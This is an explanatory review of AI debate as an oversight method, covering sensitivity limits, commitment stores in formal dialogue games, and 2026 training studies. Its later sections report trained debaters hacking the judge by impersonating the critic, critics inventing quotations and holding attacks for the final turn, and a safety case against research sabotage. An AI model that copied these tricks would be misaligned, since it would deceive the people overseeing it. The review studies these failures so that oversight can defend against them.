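The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, equals the stability number ρ. To calculate it, Bob looks at every group of parts that would overturn the conclusion if Alice had all of them wrong. He gives each part a weight so that every such group has a total weight of at least one and the sum of all the weights is as low as possible. That sum is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers must form one of these groups. So if Bob picks a part at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance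 of picking one she got wrong, even if he doesn't know which ones are wrong.

Suppose a claim holds if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong for the claim to fail, so Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 do, a single mistake is enough for the claim to fail, and his chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

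The table compares these cases with a claim that needs all 99 papers. The last column assumes that the argument has three levels, each as sensitive as the first, and that Alice has made as few mistakes as she can.

| What Alice claims | Fewest mistakes that overturn it | Bob's chance at each level | Average debates to catch her over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support it, and all must | 1 | 1 in 99 | 970,299 |
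| 50 of 99 support it, and a majority must | 1 | 1 in 50 | 125,000 |
| 66 of 99 support it, and a majority must | 17 | About 1 in 4 | About 59 |

With a limit on ρ, the chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate is at least 1 in ρᵈ. If the debate is repeated somewhat more than ρᵈ times, Bob will very likely catch Alice at least once. An honest Alice survives any number of repetitions, as long as she can answer every sub-claim and split her argument within the limit.

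Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against any Bob. If her answer is wrong, Bob only needs to follow the random procedure, and no choice of lies can bring her risk below the guaranteed level. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning probabilities may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, and the guarantee covers only an average over many questions, so a prover could still be wrong on a small share of them. The new guarantee holds for each question separately.

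### A limit on asking people

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that people can question, one query at a time, but can't look inside. If every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, finding out whether the conclusion is true takes a number of queries proportional to ρᵈ. This holds even if the judge can read the whole argument and an honest Bob helps.

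This is because a judge who asks too few questions will leave some small group of final claims mostly unexamined. Changing the correct answers in that group would reverse the conclusion, but the judge would usually see the same evidence. For our 1,024 steps, a judge who wants to be right at least 90% of the time in either case must ask at least 820 questions.

The proof assumes Bob knows nothing about the final claims except what he learns by asking. A debater that can recognize the bad step does much better, as the honest debater did with the primes. The limit applies to obfuscated arguments, where skill at the subject gives no clue to where the error is. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could overcome this limit by using Bob's knowledge or the limits on Alice's computing power.

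They also consider looking inside human judgment instead of treating it as a black box. Some of the most powerful results in the theory of proofs use the internal structure of a computation, but doing this with human judgment would mean reading the code that implements it, which they find implausible. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the opposing debater and has a single AI prover convince the judge, but it relies on similar conditions. According to Li and colleagues, its method works when the computation can tolerate errors in a small share of the human answers, or when those answers follow a special algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity, and nobody has shown that human judgments satisfy the second.

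### What a safety case would rest on

Researchers have started to build safety cases on these results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one in May 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results, so the developer would train it through debate to give correct answers and keep training it while it works.

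The sketch compares debate with a process too large to run, in which debaters expand every argument and counterargument and simulated human judges rule on every branch. Training is supposed to produce nearly the same answers with far less computation. Obfuscated arguments prevent this, because the full process would reach the false step and a single debate would probably miss it. Buhl and colleagues therefore relied on prover-estimator debate, which its designers had not yet published.

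They also needed stability, but left the space for evidence of it blank. They noted that a lack of stability should make the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because it would give no answer to such questions. A developer could still end up with an agent whose correct work on delicate problems rarely passes. One improvement they hoped for was a protocol that doesn't need stability. The October 2026 limit makes that harder to achieve, at least for protocols that can locate the error only by asking people questions.

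Besides closing the stability gap, the developer would have to show that training reaches the intended strategies, that the model isn't holding back during training, and that human judges make few systematic mistakes. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Guan and Hou's small models provide little evidence about whether a frontier model would learn the right strategies.

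### Commitment when nobody can find the error

Random checking works only because Alice has committed to her answers. Suppose she falsely claims that 66 of the 99 papers support her, but doesn't have to say which. When Bob picks a bad paper, she can say it was among the 33 she never relied on. She can do this every time, so Bob will never catch her. If she has to mark all 99 papers before he chooses, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of catching her with one check, even though neither of them knows which papers are bad.

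The same rule gives Bob only a 1 in 1,024 chance against a chain with one false step. Recording the steps more carefully or questioning more copies won't improve those odds, because the dishonest debater doesn't need to change its claims or hide a contradiction. The rules have to limit how much a conclusion can depend on any one step, as both of the newer protocols do.

That limit makes debate harder for honest debaters. One whose correct proof has 1,024 necessary steps must find a less fragile argument, have software check the proof, or accept that the judge will need hundreds of checks to trust it.

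## Recording commitments: formal dialogue games played by language models

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice has to mark every sub-claim true or false, so her commitments are clear. When debaters use ordinary prose, someone has to work out which claims each of them has made, accepted or withdrawn. Philosophers and computer scientists have designed formal dialogue games with fixed rules for recording this, and researchers have recently had language models play them.

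### From Hamblin to Prakken

Hamblin followed *Fallacies* with a 1971 article on mathematical models of dialogue. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2013), a paper that dates from around 2000, describes a system that represents scientific debates about whether a chemical causes cancer. McBurney and Parsons cite Hamblin's article and Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue* for the system's commitment stores.

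Each participant's commitment store records claims and the degree of support for each, such as "plausible" or "confirmed". A claim enters the store when the participant asserts it or accepts it from someone else, and leaves when the participant retracts it. Anyone who asserts a claim must give an argument for it as soon as another participant asks.

McBurney and Parsons also keep a store for Nature, which records each claim's status in the debate as a whole. In their example, a participant argues that a chemical causes cancer in people because it does so in rats. Nature's entry for this claim rises from "open" to "confirmed", since nobody has argued against it, then falls to "plausible" when someone replies that the human body produces the chemical naturally. Because a claim can become "confirmed" before anyone has answered it, a dishonest debater in AI debate could exploit this by making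 a false claim too late for a reply.

Walton and Krabbe also sorted dialogues into six types. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists them as persuasion, negotiation, information-seeking, deliberation, inquiry and eristic dialogue (quarrelling). AI debate is closest to persuasion, which begins with a conflict of opinion and aims to resolve it. Henry Prakken's 2006 general framework for persuasion dialogues includes the effect rules that Kovařík and Carey thought a theory of commitments in AI debate would need. Robinson and colleagues built a version of the framework into PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and language models can debate each other.

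### Six moves and two stores

The framework has six moves. The table lists the replies that PERSUASIO permits, adapted from Prakken, and each move's effect on the speaker's commitment store.

| Move | Permitted replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: assert a statement | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede it or question it | Adds the statement |
| Why: ask for reasons | Give reasons or retract the statement | None |
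| Since: give reasons for a statement | Ask why, concede or question any of the reasons | Adds the reasons |
| Question: ask where the opponent stands | Claim the statement, claim the opposite or retract it | None |
| Concede: accept the opponent's statement | None | Adds that statement |
| Retract: withdraw a statement | None | Removes the statement |

A debater may make several moves in one turn and may reply to earlier moves as well as the latest one. A debater who concedes the opponent's initial claim or retracts their own loses immediately.

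The rules make evasion somewhat harder, because a debater questioned about a claim can't answer with a new question, the way OpenAI's dishonest debaters did. But the table doesn't allow a debater to deny an opponent's reason directly. The debater has to question the reason, wait for the opponent to claim it outright, and then claim the opposite. In a short debate, an honest debater may not have enough turns to do this.

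Suppose the two sides in the waterworks debate played by these rules, with three statements in dispute:

- A: The surge stopped the pump.
- B: There was a surge at two o'clock.
- C: The pump was running at two o'clock.

| Move | Dishonest debater's store | Honest debater's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dishonest debater claims A | A | Empty |
| 2. Honest debater asks why A | A | Empty |
| 3. Dishonest debater says A, since B and C | A, B, C | Empty |
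| 4. Honest debater concedes B | A, B, C | B |
| 5. Honest debater questions C | A, B, C | B |
| 6. Dishonest debater retracts C | A, B | B |

The honest debater makes moves four and five in the same turn. It concedes B, which is safe because B is true, and questions C, which the log contradicts. The dishonest debater anticipates what will follow and withdraws C. It doesn't lose the debate by doing so, because C was not its initial claim.

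### What to do about a withdrawn claim

If the rules forbade retraction, the dishonest debater would have to say at move six whether the pump was running, and either answer would expose it, as in the first waterworks example. But an honest debater who had misread the log would face the same problem.

McBurney and Parsons let participants retract an assertion at any time. They also ban self-contradiction, but only among claims still in the store, so a debater who retracts C can then assert the opposite. The dishonest debater could tell all three of its stories about the pump, retracting each before telling the next, and its store would stay consistent.

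PERSUASIO is looser in that the rules Robinson and colleagues give for updating a store include no check for contradictions. The software adds each new claim unless the store already contains something similar. They did tell the models to keep their replies coherent with their earlier commitments.

Krabbe's compromise would make more difference to the example, because withdrawing a reason also removes the argument it supported. A surge at two o'clock doesn't show that the surge stopped the pump unless the pump was running then. Once C is withdrawn, A has no supporting argument, and the dishonest debater has to produce a new one in front of the judge.

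The judge also needs to know which claims each debater has withdrawn. After move six, the dishonest debater's store contains A and B, just as if it had never said that the pump was running. A judge who saw only the current store would miss the withdrawal, which is the most revealing event in the debate. AI debate would therefore need a history of each store that marks withdrawn claims.

### 192 political debates

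Robinson and colleagues used PERSUASIO to test whether debaters who sound persuasive also do well under the formal rules. They ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. Twelve were between people, 36 between a person and a model, and 144 between models. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium.

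Each model played in three forms. In the basic form, the model wrote its replies from the rules, the commitment stores and the debate so far. In the multi-agent form, separate components drafted sentences for each permitted type of move, and another component chose the most persuasive ones. The third form added examples retrieved from a database of political arguments.

Robinson and colleagues assigned each debater a left-wing or right-wing side and limited each turn to five sentences. A debate was a draw if nobody had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person was taking part.

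They then ranked the debaters in two ways. The formal ranking used the wins, losses and draws that the platform recorded. To rank perceived persuasiveness, they recruited 3,234 people online to compare pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates. The speakers compared in each pair argued for the same political side. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs, which produced 9,702 judgments. Both rankings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each debater's strength from how often it beat the others.

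The nine model versions took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, a student ranked first and several models dropped many places. The table shows some of the largest changes and one model whose rank hardly changed.

| Debater | Rank for perceived persuasiveness | Rank under the formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
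| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The two rankings put 88 of the 231 possible pairs of debaters in opposite orders. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' rhetorical polish doesn't reliably come with sound argument. Retrieval and the multi-agent design generally made models seem more persuasive but had mixed effects on their formal results.

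Under the formal rules, the models no longer took all the top places, but they still did better than the students on average. Their average place was 8th, compared with about 14th for the students, and none of the models finished below 14th.

The two rankings differ in how much of a debate they cover, as well as in their standard of persuasion. The readers saw four turns, while the formal result depended on how the whole debate ended. Mistral Medium never debated a person, which makes its second place hard to interpret. Robinson and colleagues ran no significance tests and say they cannot tell whether the rankings disagree more than they would by chance.

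### Winning by refusing to concede

A more serious weakness of the formal ranking is that, in debates between models, each model judged whether it had made a concession or retraction that should lose it the debate. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people in a debate often recognize for themselves that someone has undermined their position. They acknowledge that some models may admit defeat more readily than others, and suggest comparing the results with an independent adjudicator's.

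A debater that never conceded or retracted its initial claim could not lose. It would win if its opponent gave in and draw otherwise, and each draw counted as half a win. The instructions may have encouraged debaters to hold to their claims, since in the multi-agent form the component that chose the final sentences was told to treat concessions and retractions as the least persuasive of the six moves.

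A high rank under the formal rules could therefore reflect strong arguments, reluctance to concede, or an opponent that conceded readily. Robinson and colleagues suggest that models did worse under these rules because they are better at writing fluent prose than at planning an argument. Some models may also have conceded too easily.

In AI debate, a judge would decide the winner, which removes the most obvious reward for refusing to concede. A dishonest debater could still refuse, but the judge would have a record of what it had failed to answer. Prakken's rules are more useful for keeping that record than for choosing a winner, since a debater with a wrong answer has no reason to admit defeat.

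PERSUASIO also can't show whether the record helps a judge recognize the truth, because its debaters argued for assigned political positions and there was no list of correct answers. The students argued for both sides at different times. A test of deception would need questions with known answers, and to show a benefit, the same judges would have to do better with the stores than without them.

### Playing the game without seeing its structure

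de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a different rulebook, called DE, which Yuan and others designed for educational debates. A player can assert a statement, question it, ask why, withdraw a commitment or demand that the other side resolve whether the statement holds. Someone who faces a direct question can answer only yes, no or "no commitment".

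Before the main experiment, de Wynter and Yuan limited the number of questions and added rules for conceding. The original rules didn't deal adequately with concessions, and the model sometimes questioned every point its opponent made.

A dishonest debater could also exploit a duty to answer by asking for reasons for every true statement, then for reasons for those reasons, until the honest debater ran out of turns. Limiting the number of questions prevents this, but it also gives the honest debater fewer chances to make an opponent clarify a vague claim.

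de Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates on topics ranging from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the UK should legalize cannabis. In 28 of them, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo with the DE rules, and in ten a person debated ordinary ChatGPT. The other 13 were between models that followed the rules. People rated the model with the rules as more persuasive than ChatGPT, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.1.

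Ten of the 28 people who faced the rule-following model conceded, but only 11% said that they had changed their minds. De Wynter and Yuan link the concessions to people dropping out, so some participants may have conceded because they wanted to stop. A concession commits a debater to a claim without showing that the debater believes it, since a tired or outmatched debater may grant something that it still thinks is false.

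The researchers then asked five professional annotators and four other models to label the arguments in the transcripts. The labels included whether a speaker had given reasons, whether those reasons were consistent and relevant, and whether the speaker had addressed counterarguments. The human annotators agreed closely with one another, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.6, and no model averaged above about 0.3. All four models too often labeled a speaker as having given no reasons.

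The models' verdicts were also inconsistent with their own scores. A judge should normally pick the side whose arguments it gave the higher total score. The human annotators did so 73% of the time, compared with 55% on average for the models and only 35% for DeepSeek R1.

de Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models can carry on a persuasive debate without understanding it. The evidence is weaker than that, because the models that labelled the transcripts were not the ones that had debated, and a model may fail at a labelling task for other reasons. de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in the abstract of the published version, write that models are "unable to show comprehension" of such structures, which is closer to what the labels can establish. But for commitment rules, the labelling result is worrying enough. A model that can't tell whether a speaker has given a reason will have trouble recording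 what each claim rests on.

### A claim, a ground and a stance

Having debaters write in a fixed format can make the record easier to keep. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, tried this with groups of three models that answer medical questions and then vote. They were concerned that models can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In their example, all three models recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three different accounts of how the drug works, which can't all be true.

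Under the Grounded Debate Protocol, a model must divide its reasoning into specific claims and give a ground for each, such as a named disease, mechanism or guideline. After reading the other models' answers, it must agree with, disagree with or extend a particular claim. If it disagrees, it must give a ground of its own. A model should change its answer only if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning or another model offers a more convincing ground.

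Wang and Yang tested the protocol with Qwen 2.5 on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set modelled on US medical licensing exams, and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench. When models chose the same answer, software matched the steps in their reasoning, measured how similar the matched steps were in meaning and flagged contradictions. The table gives the results before and after one round of debate.

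| Questions | Protocol | Similarity before and after | Contradictions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Ordinary debate | 0.801 to 0.787 | 10.4% to 3.5% |
| MedQA | Grounded Debate Protocol | 0.835 to 0.912 | 11.7% to 9.8% |
| MedThink-Bench | Ordinary debate | 0.801 to 0.769 | 14.4% to 5.4% |
| MedThink-Bench | Grounded Debate Protocol | 0.836 to 0.914 | 13.7% to 12.7% |

Ordinary debate made contradictions rarer but also made the models' reasoning slightly less similar, a pattern Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion. With the new protocol, similarity rose sharply. On a combined measure of similarity and contradiction, the protocol beat ordinary debate by 1.4 to 1.6 standard deviations, and by 2.0 in a smaller test with Llama 3.3.

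Some of the rise in similarity may come from the format. Models that write in the same three fields and respond to each other's claims will tend to use the same words, whether or not they share an understanding. Three annotators rated 50 pairs of answers, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.31) with the similarity score. Wang and Yang note that the narrow range of scores in this sample would weaken any correlation.

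On MedQA, flagged contradictions after debate were nearly three times as common under the new protocol as under ordinary debate. This may be partly an artefact, because the comparison left out the 15.2% of questions in ordinary debate on which too few models agreed on an answer. If Wang and Yang count all those questions as full of contradictions, the rate for ordinary debate rises to 18.2%. Definite claims may also make disagreements easier to detect, which is what a commitment rule is supposed to do.

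All three models in this experiment were trying to answer correctly, so none had a reason to invent a ground or misrepresent another model's claim. The protocol is a set of prompt instructions, with no penalty for ignoring them. A dishonest debater could follow the format while citing a guideline that doesn't exist, so the judge would still need a way to check the ground. The stance is probably the most useful part for AI debate, because it ties each reply to a specific claim and makes avoided claims easier to notice.

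### Can software keep the record?

PERSUASIO's software must classify each sentence as one of the six moves before it can update a store. Robinson and colleagues tested this on 60 sentences, about ten of each type. All three models labelled roughly two-thirds of the sentences correctly, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. If errors were independent, a model this accurate would label ten moves in a row correctly less than 2% of the time.

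Many of the mistakes confused requests for reasons with neutral questions, which call for different replies but don't change a commitment store. Robinson and colleagues also tested GPT-4o without these two types, leaving four moves that all change a store. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, was still only about 0.75 out of 1. The test weights common and rare moves equally, so accuracy in a typical debate might differ.

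Even when claims are labeled correctly, it can be hard to decide whether two of them mean the same thing. Before adding a claim, PERSUASIO uses a model to check whether the store already contains something similar. The dishonest debater might first say that the pump was running and later that it was barely turning. If the software treats these as the same claim, it discards the new wording and misses the change of story. If it treats them as different, it keeps both but doesn't record that the debater has shifted its position.

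Errors in the record can also hurt an honest debater. It might write, "I accept that a surge can stop a pump." If the software recorded this as accepting that the surge did stop the pump, the debate would end in the liar's favour.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that tracks what each claim depends on. A language model reads every message in a conversation and labels it with one or more of eight operations, such as observing a fact, proposing a hypothesis, undermining one or revising a claim. A conventional program then updates a map showing the claims, the links between them and whether each still stands. Withdrawn claims stay on the map but are marked as no longer standing.

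To check a new statement, the program finds the matching claim on the map and follows the links to every claim that supports it. The statement passes only if all of those claims still stand. When someone withdraws a claim, the program can follow the links in reverse to find every conclusion that depended on it, directly or indirectly.

This would automate Krabbe's rule about withdrawn reasons. In the waterworks debate, the map would link A to B and C. When the dishonest debater retracted C, the program would flag A as having lost part of its support. If that debater had used A to argue that the electricity company should pay for repairs, the program would flag that conclusion too.

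He and colleagues tested the program on 64 scenarios, using the correct links and withdrawing one claim in each. The program found the exact set of affected conclusions in all 64 scenarios when it followed every link, including indirect ones, but in only 13 when it looked one step along the map. The search takes less than a millionth of a second in a conversation of 2,000 turns.

He and colleagues prove that the program finds exactly the conclusions whose recorded support includes the withdrawn claim. The proof applies to the map, which is only as accurate as the language model's reading of the conversation. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers that the researchers wrote, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, assigned exactly the right set of operations to 63% of messages. On the four turns where a claim's status changed or the engineers began to consider something new, Claude Sonnet 4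 was exactly right 30% of the time and GPT-4o was exactly right 50% of the time. Some of the errors were partial, and a test this small gives only a rough idea of accuracy.

The model did far better when the changes were explicit. On logic problems where successive edits add or remove premises, GPT-4o correctly recorded a removal in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. Debates are more like the engineers' conversation, because people rarely announce that they are removing a premise.

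Deliberate evasion would make the task even harder. He and colleagues assume that an attacker can choose the statement that the program checks but cannot tamper with the conversation record or the map. But a dishonest debater writes half of the conversation, so it could word a claim so that the model records it as a hypothesis, or leave out the link between a premise and its conclusion so that withdrawing the premise has no effect.

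Debaters could avoid much of this by labelling their own moves. OpenAI's rules similarly required debaters to mark each objection as conceded or challenged. To withdraw a claim, a debater could be required to choose "retract" on a form and select the claim from the record. The form could also require it to list the claims that each new argument depends on, and the opponent could object if one was missing. The software would no longer have to guess which move a debater was making, but someone would still have to notice when a debater reintroduced a withdrawn claim in different words.

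### Contradictions without an intent to deceive

Even if the software keeps a perfect record and finds a contradiction, the judge still has to decide whether the contradiction indicates deception, because language models can be inconsistent when they have nothing to gain from it.

In Wang and Yang's medical experiments, instances of the same underlying model answered the same question independently before any debate. Even among instances that chose the same answer, the software flagged contradictions in 10% to 14% of the matched steps in ordinary answers. Some of these flags are probably false positives, but the result supports the worry that copies of an honest debater could contradict each other under cross-examination.

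Models also lose track of what a conversation has already changed. He and colleagues used logic problems in which a model has to reconsider a conclusion after each of seven edits. GPT-4o got all seven right in 16% of 930 scenarios when it worked from the text alone, and in 35% when it had the list of premises that still applied. This is a strict measure, since a model that was right 77% of the time on each edit would get all seven right about 16% of the time.

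In another test, a model reads a long list of facts and must give the current value of one of them. Later entries replace over a third of the facts. GPT-4o answered correctly 40% of the time with the shortest list. When the map supplied the facts that still stood, it averaged 98% across lists of all lengths. He and colleagues also cite a study of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did 39% worse on average when information arrived over several turns instead of all at once.

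These tests mostly measure whether a model keeps up with changes to facts supplied by someone else, so they are only indirect evidence of how often it contradicts its own claims. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. Still, an honest debater that relied on a premise it had already withdrawn would look the same as a dishonest one trying to reintroduce it.

How much a contradiction should count against a debater depends on how often honest debaters contradict themselves. Suppose contradictions appear in 30% of dishonest debaters' records and 20% of honest debaters' records. A judge who initially considers a debater equally likely to be honest or dishonest should be only 60% confident that the debater is dishonest after finding a contradiction. If better models or better records cut the honest rate to 2%, a contradiction would justify about 94% confidence. A commitment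 store that debaters can consult before they write might therefore do as much good by preventing honest mistakes as by catching lies, but it would also help dishonest debaters stay consistent.

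## Debaters trained to win: late arguments, fixed answers and unrewarded concessions

The models in most of those experiments were instructed to argue. Training instead rewards whatever persuades the judge, so a trained debater may use the rules in ways that nobody suggested. In 2026, several groups trained capable debaters on a judge's verdicts, or imitated such training, and studied how the debaters used what the rules allowed.

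### One answer and one critic

These studies use a proposer-critic protocol, in which the proposer answers a question and explains its reasoning, the critic responds, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. The critic has no answer to defend. Earlier training work, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, assigned each debater an answer to argue for, whether or not it was correct. A proposer picks its own answer, so training can improve the answers as well as the arguments for them.

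Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics to play both Alice, who proposes a solution, and Bob, who criticizes it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts provide the reward for training another.) The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

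Under the judge's instructions, Alice wins if her "original" final answer is correct. In a longer version of the debate, where Alice replies to Bob, she could otherwise give a careless answer and then adopt his correction. As Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a developer would keep only Alice's first response once the model was in use. The rule therefore bases her reward on the response that users would see.

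This is a form of precommitment, like naming a digit in the image game of Irving and colleagues, but it binds only Alice. Bob commits to nothing before he reads the solution, and he may lie. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare him to a "highly motivated defense attorney" and accept his lies as long as Alice's answers improve.

The rule also binds Alice only to her final answer, so she can defend it with new reasoning after Bob refutes the old. Kenton and colleagues point out that this makes the judge's work harder, because a flawed argument can still end in the right answer. A judge who accepts that Bob has found a flaw may then have to solve the problem on its own.

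### What training did to the answers

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two simpler kinds of training. In one, the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without any criticism. In the other, software rewarded Alice for matching the known answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge's verdicts could achieve. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems not used in training.

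| Source of the reward | Who speaks | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | Alice | 72.6% |
| Judge, after debate | Alice, then Bob | 74.7% |
| Known answers | Alice | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit, but its more important advantage came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell and the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With debate, the judge's performance held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is safer to use.

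The baseline's solutions show how Alice hacked the judge. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and Alice must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. She assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 already, or might receive it after typing some of the others, so the correct answer is 704. Alice's solution included comments written as if by Bob, who wasn't taking part, saying that he could find no flaws, and the judge accepted it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions impersonated the judge or Bob.

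The rule about the original answer can't explain why debate did better, because the judge had the same instruction in the baseline. Alice also had only one turn in both, so she couldn't revise anything. The gain came from adding a critic, and perhaps partly from slower training. For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower and trained Alice to solve problems on only half of each batch, so judge hacking may have come later partly because she had learned less. The two-point difference in peak accuracy is also less certain than their statistics suggest, because they treat several attempts at one question as independent.

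Debate training depended on a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without it, his critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a limit, he used bold type, capitals and demands that the judge rule against Alice. A commitment rule wouldn't prevent any of this, because Bob can write long critiques, add emphasis and make demands without contradicting his earlier claims.

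### Adding rounds and improving the critic

In the longer version, Alice writes a rebuttal after Bob's critique. The rebuttal brought no benefit with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge stayed most reliable with the rebuttal, did worse with only a critique and did worst with neither. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, accuracy under the weak judge nearly matched accuracy in the shorter debate under the ordinary judge.

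Bob often bluffed in front of the weak judge. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed she had misread the question. In one debate, he asked the judge to examine her calculation of a derivative but didn't say what was wrong with it. Alice used her rebuttal to explain that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge ruled for her. A rule requiring Bob to name a specific mistake would have stopped that bluff, but not the invented quotations.

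Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a way of supervising AI, imitated training without changing any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in debates with a third round, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which draws N solutions and keeps the one the judge scores highest, so a larger N imitates more training to win. They could do the same for the critic by keeping the critique that lowered the score most.

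The experiment used 28 questions from three sets, which covered programming problems, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. Programming solutions selected by the judge's score alone won more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the puzzles. On the proofs, a rebuttal made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Extra thinking time helped more than debate did on the proofs.

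Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference to accuracy on average, a null result for self-play (improving both debaters against each other). Most of the benefit came from having any critic at all. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where training against a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that Alice can learn over many questions a trick that works against a fixed critic, whereas best-of-N selection treats each question separately. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit.

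One of their examples suggests why a critique that scores better isn't always better. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a centre with two points attached, its formula gave six. One critic also calculated six, and the judge still leaned towards the program. Another critic gave the average as four. The judge accepted that number without checking it, and its support for the program fell to zero. Both figures were wrong. The average is five, because it takes one step to reach the first point and another four, on average, to reach the second.

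The debaters in that study had no hidden reasoning, so the critics thought aloud. A critic would often list a flaw, realize that it wasn't one and move on, and by the time it found a real mistake, the judge had reason to distrust it. Public records of retractions would also give judges reason to distrust honest critics, unless the critics could think in private before committing to a claim.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a proposer-critic debate without any training. Their critic chose whether to agree with the answer before the speeches began, and neither side could change position afterwards. On programming problems and puzzles, they compared this debate with a proposer arguing alone. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped when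 the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The table compares the commitments in these studies with the effect of later speeches.

| Study | What binds the proposer | What binds the critic | Effect of rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | The judge rules on its first answer | A word limit, but no fixed position | Helped only with the weakened judge |
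| Arcadia Alignment | It may not concede or rewrite its answer | It may not concede | Helped on programs and puzzles, hurt on proofs |
| Elasky and colleagues | It may not change position | It must agree or disagree in advance and keep to that | No measurable change |

None of these researchers removed a commitment and kept the rest of the debate the same, so the last column shows the effect of extra speeches, not of a commitment rule. To measure the effect of fixing Alice's answer, Kenton and colleagues would have to train her in the longer debate twice, once with a judge that ignores revised answers and once with a judge that accepts them. Elasky and colleagues' result doesn't show that later speeches are harmless in training, because their critics had never had the chance to learn to exploit a final turn.

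### Saving the attack for the last turn

Another 2026 study suggests how a critic can learn to use a final turn. Researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to play both roles in debates on school competition mathematics problems. The problems were easy for the model, as Kenton and colleagues note, so the MATS researchers limited its reasoning to make them harder. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the same Qwen model in others.

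The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training on the judge's verdict alone but worse than training on known answers, though each method was run only once. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. As training went on, the judge rejected more and more correct answers because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. The proposer apparently kept improving because it still had a better chance of winning with a correct answer than with a wrong one.

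In the longer debates, the critic had two turns. It learned to say in the first turn that the solution looked correct and in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply, that the solution was wrong.

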